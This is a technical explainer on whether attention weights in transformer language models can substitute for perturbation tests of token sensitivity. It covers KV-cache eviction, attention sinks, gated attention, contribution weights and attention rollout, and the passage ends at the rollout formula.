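# Attention Scores as a Substitute for Measuring Token Sensitivity in Language Models

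## What attention weights and token sensitivity are

A large language model generates text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it, which are called the context. Some context tokens affect the prediction strongly and others hardly at all. Token sensitivity measures how much the model's output changes when someone perturbs a context token in a specified way, such as by deleting it.

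A perturbation test measures token sensitivity directly by changing the context, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. Testing every token of a 1,000-token prompt separately takes 1,000 extra runs. Almost all current language models are transformers, which mix information between tokens in proportions called attention weights, computed for each text. These weights take far less compute to obtain because the model already calculates them when it runs. Using them in place of sensitivity assumes that a token with a large weight has a large effect on the output.

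### How a transformer computes attention

A transformer represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Layers do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it, and the running total is known as the residual stream. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_t^{\ell j} + m_t^{\ell}$$

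Attention head $j$ adds the contribution $a_t^{\ell j}$, and a feed-forward network adds $m_t^{\ell}$. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Only the heads move information between positions, so any influence of an earlier token on a later one has to pass through them.

Each head multiplies a token's residual stream by three matrices, fixed since training, to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To compute position $t$, the head takes the query $q_t$ and matches it against the key $k_i$ of every token up to and including $t$. The softmax function turns the matches into weights:

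$$\alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $\alpha_{ti}$ is the attention weight that position $t$ gives to token $i$. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. If three tokens have scaled matches of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head output is the average of the value vectors under these weights, $o_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti} v_i$. One more matrix multiplication turns it into the contribution $a_t^{\ell j}$. (Normalization and the encoding of token positions are left out of these formulas.)

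Each attention weight belongs to one head, in one layer, at one position. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examined a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with 48 layers of 40 heads, which gives 1,920 weights for every pair of tokens. An attention score sums or averages these weights into a single number per token. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) adds up the weights on all tokens of a source sentence and averages over the tokens of the response, separately for each head. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores used by two well-known memory-saving methods. H2O sums all the attention a token has received since the model first processed it, while SnapKV counts only attention from the most recent queries. Two attention scores for the same token in the same text can therefore differ because they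 combine the weights differently.

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decoding, it generates the response one token at a time, and each new token's query needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so its keys and values don't change as more are added. The model can therefore keep them in memory, in what is called the KV cache.

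The cache saves time without changing the output. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that six models each generated the same 30 tokens with the cache as without it when always choosing the most probable token. But the cache takes up a lot of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters may need roughly 320 KiB of cache per token, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management. Each decoding step also has to read this data from memory again. These demands have led to interest in eviction, which permanently discards cache entries, and in ways to identify, with little computation, which entries the model can do without.

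### What sensitivity depends on

A token does not have one sensitivity. The number depends on the perturbation, on the output measured and on the moment of measurement. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, formalize the test with a measurement function $\phi$, which runs the model on a prompt and returns a single number. If $x$ is the full context and $x_{-i}$ the context with token $i$ perturbed, the sensitivity is the difference

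$$S_i = \phi(x) - \phi(x_{-i})$$

or, where the output is a whole distribution rather than a number, some distance between the two outputs. In one of their examples the prompt held twelve short passages and a question about the color that a certain coating turns when heated. $\phi$ was the log-probability of the model's original answer. Removing the passage that stated the color caused the largest fall, as one would hope.

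### Five ways to perturb a token

The most direct way to perturb a token is to delete it from the text and run the model on what remains. This shifts every later token one position earlier, and the remaining characters may split into different tokens. To avoid these side effects, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) changes the attention mask instead, so that no query can attend to the token's key.

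Liaw and colleagues show that hiding a token in this way is exactly equivalent to deleting it, apart from the positions. If every head in every layer leaves token $i$ out of both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax, then attention in the first layer gives every other token the same output as it would if $i$ were absent. The rest of the layer works on each position separately, so the other tokens' residual streams also match those of a run without $i$. The same argument applies to each later layer. The equivalence holds only if the token is hidden from the start. If masking begins after prefill, the rest of the prompt has already used information from the token, so the mask has the same effect as eviction.

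Eviction removes token $i$'s keys and values from the cache and leaves all other entries unchanged. But when a later token attended to $i$, part of $i$'s value vector entered that token's residual stream, and from there its keys and values in higher layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, describe two routes by which a passage affects future output. Eviction blocks the direct route, in which new tokens attend to the passage's own entries, but not the indirect one, in which they attend to the entries of later tokens that the model computed with the passage in view.

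Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, isolated the indirect route. They gave GPT-OSS-120B a prompt that opened with "My name is" and a surname, followed by a document. They kept only the cache entries for the later segment, reused them in a new request and asked for the name. The model produced the right surname for 35 of 100 names in at least one of three attempts, although no token of the name was in the cache. When the original prompt contained no name, it produced none of them. The original prompt also contained an instruction to repeat the name, which probably encouraged later tokens to carry it, so 35% is not an estimate for ordinary text. The result does prove that cache entries for later tokens can carry information about an earlier one.

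Evicting text from the cache can give very different results from deleting it. Li and colleagues placed two sentences in a long text that gave different "magic numbers" for the same key, removed the cache entries of the earlier sentence, shifted the remaining entries to close the gap, and asked for the number. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave exactly the remaining number in 0% to 3% of cases, depending on the length of the text. When they recomputed everything after the removed sentence, which is true deletion, it was right every time. In the same test, Qwen3-8B's typical wrong answer contained the remaining number plus unrelated ones, which points more to a damaged cache than to leakage of the old number. Leakage was clearer in their question-answering tests, where the removed text was a misleading passage. About half of Qwen3-8B's 329 errors after removal repeated what that passage had suggested.

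So eviction can have less effect than deletion if later tokens already hold the relevant information. It can have more effect if the remaining entries are no longer consistent with each other. The two have the same effect only when the model has processed nothing since the token. Eviction can also be partial, because most methods decide separately for each head, and a token evicted from one head may remain available in another.

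Replacement puts something else in the token's place, so the text stays the same length. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) changes "He is a green hand" to "He is a [MASK] hand", on the view that a mask token removes the word's meaning without making the input unnatural. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found that masking led to degenerate outputs in text-generating models, so they filled the gaps with tokens from other examples instead. They also found that the choice between deleting and replacing tokens can change how well attention appears to work. They kept the fifth of the tokens with the most attention, perturbed the rest, and counted how often this preserved the model's prediction better than keeping a random fifth. For Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention beat random choice 86.4% of the time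 when they deleted the other tokens, but 42.6% of the time, worse than chance, when they replaced them. This was the most extreme case among 28 pairs of model and dataset, and the switch changed the conclusion in five of them.

A merge replaces two or more tokens, or their cache entries, with one combined token or entry. This saves memory while keeping some of the information that eviction would destroy. Unlike a deletion test, a merge test measures whether the model's output depends on the differences between the tokens. Merging two near-duplicates may therefore be harmless even if deleting both would ruin the answer.

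| Perturbation | What changes | What later tokens retain of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The text, and the positions of later tokens | Nothing |
| Hiding from the start | Every head's access to the token; positions stay | Nothing |
| Eviction | The token's cache entries | Whatever they took before the eviction |
| Replacement | The token's content; length stays | Nothing, but they take in the substitute |
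| Merge | Several tokens or entries become one | A blend, plus whatever they took before a merge in the cache |

### Which output, and when

The most common output measure is the log-probability of a fixed response. The tester generates one response from the model and computes its log-probability with and without the token. The difference, $S_i$, is positive if the token made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely.

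A second measure compares the full probability distributions over the next token, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$, where $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the perturbed one. It is never negative, and it is zero if nothing changes. It can be positive even when the log-probability of the response stays the same. Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6, "green" 0.3 and "red" 0.1, and answers "blue". If a perturbation swaps the probabilities of "green" and "red", the log-probability of "blue" does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.22.

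The coarsest measure is whether the final answer changes. If "blue" drops from 0.6 to 0.45 and "green" rises to 0.4, both finer measures change, but a model that always picks the most probable token still answers "blue". A coarse measure is often useful for long chains of reasoning, because the wording can vary widely while the answer stays correct. Wang and colleagues judge eviction methods by the share of correct final answers, averaged over several independently sampled runs.

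Sensitivity depends on when it is measured, because a token may have little effect immediately but a large effect later. Bogdan and colleagues studied this with whole sentences of mathematical reasoning. When they stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once, sentences that carried out calculations shifted the answers most. They also let the model reason to the end, 100 times with the sentence and 100 times with a different one in its place. Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt then had the largest effect, since a plan does little to change an immediate answer. In another test, they hid sentences from attention and measured the KL divergence on the later text, which they kept as originally written. These results correlated with those from the reruns at only about 0.20 on average. Sampling noise accounts for part of the low correlation, but the tests also differ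 because only the reruns let the model write a new continuation.

Attention also shifts as a model generates text. *G-KV* (2025) divides the last 512 tokens of a model's output into four windows and compares which cached tokens receive the most attention in each. The top tokens in the last window differ from those in the earlier windows, and the difference grows as fewer tokens are kept. An attention score computed from a single window can miss a token that becomes important again later.

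### Who wants the number

The right version of token sensitivity depends on its use. Context attribution traces a response to the parts of the context that produced it, so that a reader can check an answer against its sources or find the passage an attacker used to poison it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extend the idea to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In these cases the response already exists, so the natural test is to delete part of the text and measure how the log-probability of that response changes.

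Shrinking the KV cache requires predicting how eviction will affect text the model has not yet written. *SelKV* (2026) distinguishes methods that choose entries again at every decoding step, such as H2O, from methods that choose once after prefill, such as SnapKV, but both depend on this prediction. Shortening a prompt means deleting parts of it, and the aim may be to improve the answer rather than preserve it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that removing low-scoring parts of the context improved answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

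An attention score is a sum or average of shares and has no natural conversion into log-probability or accuracy, so for all of these purposes it can directly provide, at best, the correct ranking of tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two standard checks. The top-$k$ drop is how far the response's log-probability falls after deleting the $k$ highest-scoring sources; a good score produces a large fall. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the actual results of many random deletions and the results predicted by adding up the scores of the sources that remain after each deletion. When can an attention score rank tokens in the same order as the perturbation test that a given use requires, with almost no computation?

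## How an attention weight relates to the effect of deleting a token in one head

A short formula gives the exact effect of deleting a token from one attention head at one position. It uses the token's attention weight, its value vector and the head output, all of which the head already computes. Because the deletion is limited to that head and position, the formula doesn't account for information from the token that later tokens' representations already contain.

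### The deletion formula

Let $a$ be the weight that the head gives to the token, $v$ the token's value and $o$ the head output. Without the token, the sum in the softmax's denominator shrinks to a fraction $1-a$ of its former size, so every remaining weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-a)$ and the weights again sum to 1. This growth is the renormalization. The token's own part of the output, $av$, disappears. The new output is

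$$o' = \frac{o - av}{1-a}$$

and the difference between the old output and the new one is

$$o - o' = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(v - o)$$

*DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result with the opposite sign, because it subtracts the old output from the new one.

The formula's first factor depends only on the attention weight and grows quickly as the weight approaches 1. It is about 0.01 for a weight of 0.01, 1 for 0.5, and 99 for 0.99. The other factor is the difference between the token's value and the head's current output. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, conclude from the formula that attention alone is not enough, because a token matters to a head only if it receives a non-negligible weight and its value differs from the output.

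The two factors are not independent, since a token with a large weight pulls the output towards its own value. Writing the old output as a mixture, $o = av + (1-a)o'$, gives an equivalent form that is easier to reason with:

$$o - o' = a\,(v - o')$$

The change is the attention weight times the difference between the token's value and the weighted average of all the other values.

The formula still holds after the head's final matrix multiplication if $v$ and $o$ stand for the multiplied vectors. The size of the change can differ, though, because the matrix may stretch some directions and shrink others. Bilal and colleagues therefore measure the change after the multiplication.

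### What a low weight guarantees

Suppose that no value vector in the head is longer than some number $C$. An average of such vectors can't be longer than $C$ either, so $v$ and $o'$ are at most $2C$ apart, and

$$\lVert o - o' \rVert \le 2Ca$$

Deleting a token with a weight of 0.001 can therefore shift the output by at most $0.002C$. *ForesightKV* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the bound for any set of deleted tokens, with $a$ as their total weight. No smaller bound holds in general, because the change is exactly $2Ca$ when $v$ and $o'$ both have length $C$ and point in opposite directions.

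A high weight comes with no such guarantee, because $v$ and $o'$ can be equal. This matters in practice because texts repeat information. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token with value $v$, and 0.1 to other tokens whose average value is $u$. Deleting the token changes the output by $0.9(v-u)$. If the text instead contains the same information twice, and the head gives each of two identical values a weight of 0.45, deleting one of them changes the output by only about $0.08(v-u)$, because the other takes over most of its weight. This change is about eleven times smaller than the first, although the deleted token's weight is only halved.

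An attention weight therefore gives an upper bound on the effect in that head at that position, but no lower bound. The upper bound weakens when weights are averaged into a score, because an average of 0.01 over 1,000 heads can include ten heads with weights close to 1.

### A worked example

For example, a head that attends to three tokens with weights 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and values $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,4)$ outputs $(0.2, 0.4)$. The table compares deletion with zeroing, another common perturbation, which sets the token's value to the zero vector but leaves all the weights unchanged. Zeroing removes only $av$ from the sum, so the output shifts by a distance of $a\lVert v\rVert$.

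| Token | Weight | Value | Output after deletion | Shift from deletion | Shift from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | (0, 0) | (0.67, 1.33) | 1.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | (1, 0) | (0, 0.50) | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | (0, 4) | (0.22, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Attention ranks the tokens 1, 2, 3. Deletion ranks them 1, 3, 2, and zeroing ranks them 3, 2, 1. Token 3 ranks above token 2 in both tests because its value vector is four times as long as token 2's, which more than offsets having half the attention weight.

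The two tests give completely different results for token 1. Zeroing its value has no effect, because it adds nothing to the output. Deleting it redistributes its weight to tokens 2 and 3, so their contributions, and the whole output, grow by a factor of $1/0.3$, or 3.33. For tokens 2 and 3, the tests give nearly the same results. In general, zeroing and deletion have similar effects when the token's weight is small and the head output is short compared with the token's value.

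With $C = 4$, the bound $2Ca$ is 5.6, 1.6 and 0.8, well above the actual shifts. It also limits only the absolute size of the change. Token 3 has a tenth of the attention, but deleting it moves the output by 90% of the output's length.

Large relative changes are common in real models too. *MOMENTKV* (Li, Li and Lan, 2026) used the eviction method H2O to cut the cache of LLaMA-3-8B from 4,096 tokens to 128. The evicted tokens had held less than 8% of the attention on average, yet the head outputs changed by more than 20% of their length, with peaks above 60% in the shallowest layers. The average value vector of the evicted tokens was nearly orthogonal to that of the remaining tokens, so scaling up the remaining weights could not make up for the loss. However, a short head output adds little to the residual stream, so a large relative change in one head may be a small change to the stream.

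### Deleting several tokens

For a set $J$ of deleted tokens with total weight $A$, the formula becomes

$$o - o'_J = \frac{\sum_{i \in J} a_i (v_i - o)}{1-A} = A\,(\bar v_J - o'_J)$$

where $\bar v_J$ is the weighted average value of the deleted tokens and $o'_J$ that of the rest. The bound is now $2CA$. Many tokens with tiny weights can add up to a large $A$, which matters for eviction because it often removes most of the cache.

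The effects of single deletions do not add up. In the example, deleting tokens 1 and 2 together leaves only token 3 and moves the output to $(0,4)$. This shift of 3.61 is almost three times the sum of the two separate shifts. Deleting tokens 1 and 3 shifts the output by 0.89, which is less than deleting token 1 alone, because the extra deletion moves the output back towards its original value.

Because such changes can reinforce or cancel each other, finding the set of tokens of a given size whose deletion changes the output least is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Several eviction rules, including DropKV, instead rank tokens individually. This may work nearly as well when all the candidates have low weights. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches by brute force on small sets of low-attention tokens in three models. In the median case, choosing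 tokens by their individual effects shifted the output by at most 1.16 times the smallest possible amount.

### Attention sinks

Token 1 in the example has the largest weight and no content, and language models have a very similar token at the start of almost every text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports that heads above the two lowest layers of Llama-2-7B attend heavily to the first token regardless of its relevance, and names such tokens attention sinks. The pattern is stronger in larger models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token receives an average weight of at least 0.8 in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

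Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no token in the context is useful to it. If some token has a very short value vector, the head can put nearly all its weight on that token and output almost nothing. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works this way. It becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the special marker at the start of the text. In their example, the marker has the shortest value vector of all the tokens and the apostrophe has the longest.

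*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) supports this explanation with a mathematical proof for a simple case. The task is to output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. If a single-layer model gives ordinary tokens substantial weight at a position where the answer is zero, their values must be close to zero for the output to be correct. But then the model can't output their average when the trigger appears. It must instead put the weight on the first token, which carries no content in this task. As the permitted error shrinks, the first token's weight must approach 1 at every position without a trigger.

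In a model with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one such position. Ran-Milo also shows that attention whose weights do not have to sum to 1 can solve the task without a sink. The task is artificial, but its on-off pattern resembles that of the apostrophe head.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep deep models from mixing the tokens' information until the tokens become hard to tell apart. When they changed a single word in a text given to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's representations if they had removed the start marker. We would expect this from the deletion formula, because without the sink the other tokens' weights grow and the model becomes more sensitive to each of them. In small models the group trained from scratch, sinks were almost absent after training on 128-token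 texts and much stronger after training on longer ones.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) mentions another interpretation, in which the model stores information at a sink to use later. The first token cannot serve this purpose because it never attends to later tokens, so its keys and values contain nothing about the rest of the text. A sink further along could store such information.

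### What happens when the sink is removed or replaced

Xiao and colleagues discovered the importance of sinks while trying to run models on endless streams of text. The obvious way to limit memory is to cache only the most recent tokens. They tested this on a 65,000-token book and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. When the cache held the most recent 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158, and its predictions were useless. When the cache held the first four tokens of the book and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

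Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, almost as good as with the original words. The model needed tokens in those positions, but their content made little difference.

The deletion formula accounts for both results. If a sink has weight $a$ and a value near zero, the head output is close to $(1-a)m$, where $m$ is the average value of the other tokens. Evicting the sink changes the output to $m$. A head with 99% of its weight on the sink then produces about 100 times its normal output, and many heads do this at once. If a line break replaces the sink, it can serve as a sink just as well, so the head outputs stay small. The first tokens of the book are therefore among the most important in the context by the eviction test, but barely matter by the replacement test.

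Removing the initial tokens harms some models more than others. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9, while MPT-7B's rose from 15 to 460. Llama-2-7B recovered most of its performance with one initial token in the cache, and all of it with about four. Xiao and colleagues suspected that such models spread the role over several tokens because their training texts did not all begin with the same token.

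Barbero and colleagues later tested the opposite case by training a small model with the start marker always as the first token and then leaving the marker out. The share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to 0.05%, and the model's loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. When they trained a model without a fixed marker, the sink formed on whatever token came first, and adding or omitting a marker made almost no difference.

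The sink's high attention score correctly indicates that evicting it would be harmful, but the same score is misleading in context attribution, where the aim is to find the tokens whose content shaped the answer.

### Models designed without sinks

If sinks exist because a head has no other way to switch off, then giving it one should make them unnecessary. Xiao and colleagues tried a version of softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator:

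$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

where $x_i$ is the scaled match for token $i$. The weights can now sum to less than 1, as if the context contained an invisible token with a key and value of zero. In a model with 160 million parameters, this did not remove the dependence on initial tokens. Perplexity was 29,214 without any of them in the cache, 19.9 with one and 18.0 with four. A second model, trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text, did well with that one token alone. This concentrated the sink in a single place but did not eliminate it.

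Gates have worked better. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a factor between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the residual stream at the current position. A value near 0 switches the head off directly. In the simplest version, which *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses, each head has a single gate

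$$g = \sigma(xw)$$

where $x$ is the normalized residual stream, $w$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate acts after the softmax and leaves the attention weights' sum at 1.

Qiu and colleagues found that with gating, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. In a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens, the best gate also reduced perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Gating added less than 2% to the running time.

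*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that gates suppressed sinks only when they depended on the current representation, not when they were constant or depended only on the position or the token's identity. A single gate shared by all heads was also less effective than separate gates. These results fit the idea that individual heads use sinks to switch off in some contexts but not others.

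Removing the sink does not make attention weights a reliable measure of deletion effects. With a gate, the effect of deleting a token on what the head passes on becomes

$$g\,\frac{a}{1-a}\,(v-o)$$

If the gate $g$ is near 0, even a weight of 0.9 on an ordinary token has almost no effect. In a model with sinks, an inactive head has little weight left for ordinary tokens, so it adds little to an average over heads. In a gated model, an inactive head may spread its full weight over ordinary tokens, and an attention score computed without the gate includes that weight as if the head were active. Multiplying the weights by the gate would correct for this with little extra computation, since the model has already computed the gate.

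### Adding the value vector to the weight

The deletion formula contains the token's value as well as its weight, so an obvious improvement on attention scores is to include the value. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector after the head's final matrix:

$$a\,\lVert \tilde v \rVert$$

Here $\tilde v$ is the value after that multiplication. This score, called value-weighted attention, equals the shift caused by zeroing the token's value in that head, so the worked example gives 0, 0.20 and 0.40. A sink with a short value vector gets a low score despite its large weight.

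Length alone says nothing about direction, however. Two long value vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel each other and leave the output almost unchanged, while many short ones that point the same way can dominate it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take this into account by measuring how much of each token's part of the sum lies along the output:

$$c = \frac{\langle o, a\tilde v\rangle}{\lVert o\rVert^2} = a \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert} \cdot \cos(o, \tilde v)$$

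The angle brackets stand for the dot product, and $o$ is also the output after the final matrix. The cosine is 1 if the value points in the same direction as the output, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. The contribution weights of all tokens sum to 1, like attention weights, but some can be negative. In the worked example, the weights are 0, 0.2 and 0.8. In the main version, $o$ is the combined output of all heads in the layer, so a token also gets a smaller weight if its head has little influence on that output.

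For a single head, contribution weights have a simple connection to deletion. Combining the two formulas shows that deleting a token shortens the output, measured along its original direction, by a fraction

$$\frac{c-a}{1-a}$$

Deleting a token shrinks the output if the token's contribution weight is larger than its attention weight, and lengthens the output if it is smaller. For token 1 in the example, $c$ is 0 and $a$ is 0.7, so the fraction is −2.33 and the output grows to 3.33 times its former length. Contribution weight is still a different quantity from the effect of deletion. If two tokens have identical values and an attention weight of 0.5 each, both have a contribution weight of 0.5, but deleting either one leaves the output unchanged.

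Cunningham and Muça Cirone used the decomposition to measure how much of the variance in a token's contribution the attention weight explains by itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, it explained 45% for tokens after the first, which is low given that the weight is one of the three factors that make up the contribution. Adding length raised the figure to 58%, and adding direction instead raised it to 83%. Direction matters so much because value vectors point in many different ways relative to the output, with an average cosine close to 0. For the first token, attention explained only 8% of the variance.

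On average, the first token in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model received 63% of the attention but contributed 24% of the output. The reported figures for the 8-billion-parameter model are 71% and 14%, but they match those for the 3-billion-parameter model in every digit, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

The same study also found that the value vector of the first token, which acts as the sink, is short but tends to point away from those of the other tokens. Its average cosine with them is about −0.2, whereas theirs with each other is about 0.2. When a head spreads small weights over many irrelevant tokens, their values therefore add up in a shared direction, and the sink's value partly cancels the sum. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually reduced the sink's value to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily. Zeroing the value has no effect in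 the worked example, where it is already exactly zero, but real sinks make a small contribution in each of many heads.

### Testing the measures by removing tokens

To see which measure best identifies important tokens, Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared attention weights, value-weighted attention, value-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute size of the contribution weight. For each head, they averaged a token's scores over all later positions. They then removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring tokens in every layer and measured the change in perplexity. If a measure is good, removing its top tokens should change perplexity a lot, and removing its bottom tokens should change it little.

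The test used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, with school mathematics problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens. On the mathematics problems, contribution weights did best and plain attention weights did worst for every model and every share of tokens removed. Accounting for direction gave the largest single improvement. The ranking was broadly the same on the web pages, except for a deviation in DeepSeek-7B when the top tokens were removed. On multiple-choice and other question-answering tasks, Llama-3.1-8B kept its original accuracy for longer when the tokens to discard were chosen by contribution weight.

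Two design choices limit what follows from this. First, the researchers removed tokens by setting their projected values to zero without renormalizing the weights, whereas eviction does renormalize. Zeroing takes $a\tilde v$ out of the sum, and the contribution weight measures the part of $a\tilde v$ that lies along the layer's output, so the test resembles the calculation behind the measure that performed best. The test is not circular, because the researchers measured perplexity at the end of the model, after the changes had passed through all the later layers. Value-weighted attention also matches zeroing in a single head even more closely, yet it performed worse than the contribution weight. Second, none of the four measures was the deletion formula. The results therefore do not establish which measure would best predict the effect of eviction.

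The other choice was to protect sinks from removal in the main test. The researchers counted a token as a sink if its vector was almost parallel to the start marker's, and they excluded sinks because they wanted to measure the importance of content. In a separate test that allowed sinks to be removed, discarding the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while discarding those with the largest contribution weights made them decline more gradually.

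Cunningham and Muça Cirone count this collapse against attention, which had ranked tokens without meaning highest. But by the test's own rule, a large change after removing the top tokens is a success, and attention had correctly identified the tokens the models needed most. The opposite error appeared when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring tokens in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks. Most of the measures gave some of these sinks low scores, so the model's performance fell early. A measure that scores sinks low because they add little content can accurately reflect what the text contributes, but evicting tokens by that measure can still break the model.

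## From one head to the model's output

The deletion formula gives the exact change in one head's output at one position. Predicting the change in the model's answer also requires following that change through the rest of the network. Other heads add their own vectors to the same residual stream, feed-forward networks transform the sum, and later heads pass the result on to other positions. These steps can cancel a large change in one head or amplify a small one.

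### Heads with opposite effects

The residual stream at the last position determines a logit for every possible next token, which is a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability. Apart from a final normalization, the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so each head adds an amount to each logit, called the head's direct effect. A head can also affect the logits indirectly, through later components that use its output.

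*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identifies heads of both kinds in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Negative name mover heads write in the opposite direction and lower it. S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and their output makes the name movers attend less to "John".

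An attention score counts all these weights as positive. Suppose two heads each give "Mary" a weight of 0.6, and one raises its logit by 2 while the other lowers it by 1.5. The score adds the two weights, but together the heads raise the logit by only 0.5. Attention to "John" also helps the model answer "Mary". In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly heads that suppress the correct name act in the Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, these heads reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final lead. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the reduction was only 0.2 logits.

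### Feed-forward layers and mixing

A feed-forward network applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of one token's contribution depends on what the others have contributed. For example, a unit might output $\max(0, x + y - 1.5)$, where $x$ and $y$ come from two different tokens. If both are 1, the output is 0.5. Removing either one reduces the output to 0, and then removing the other has no effect.

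In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) still split the final result by token. They replaced the nonlinear function with its tangent line at the current input, which divides the logits exactly into one part per input token plus a remainder. Subtracting a token's part then estimates the prediction without that token, in a single forward pass.

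The estimate can differ from the effect of actually deleting a token because it keeps the original attention weights, normalization and tangent lines. In the example, subtracting $x$'s part gives −0.5, but the unit would output 0 if $x$ were deleted. Still, unlike an attention weight, the method follows each token through every layer. On more than 160 million pairs of tokens in one of two text collections, the measure correlated only weakly with the average attention weights of a 125-million-parameter model. The correlation was highest in the first layer. Oh and Schuler attribute the lower values in later layers to mixing.

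Mixing begins in the first layer, where each position takes in information from the tokens it attends to. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, point out that researchers often ignore this mixing when they treat attention between positions as attention between words, or add up the attention to one position over several layers. They measured the mixing in BERT, an older model whose tokens attend in both directions. A token's contribution to its own position fell steadily with depth but was typically still the largest from any single token.

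In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tracked how important information moves between positions across a model's layers. They trained a 10-layer transformer without feed-forward networks to continue number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers. They ran the model on the corrupted sequence, replaced the internal vectors at some positions with those from a clean run, and measured the change in the correct answer's logit. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the corrupted positions had almost no effect, because the difference now lay in the vectors at other positions. In the last layers, nearly all the effect was at the position that makes the prediction.

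Pretrained language models showed the same pattern, though the depth of the shift varied by task. A late layer may give little attention to a word's own position and still use the word heavily through its neighbors. This indirect route makes eviction differ from deletion.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back through these mixtures to the original tokens. The method first averages each layer's weights over its heads. This gives a matrix $W$ whose row $t$ contains the weights that position $t$ gives to every token. Each position also keeps its own residual stream, so the method adds the identity matrix $I$ and halves the result to make each row sum to 1 again:

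$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(W + I)$$

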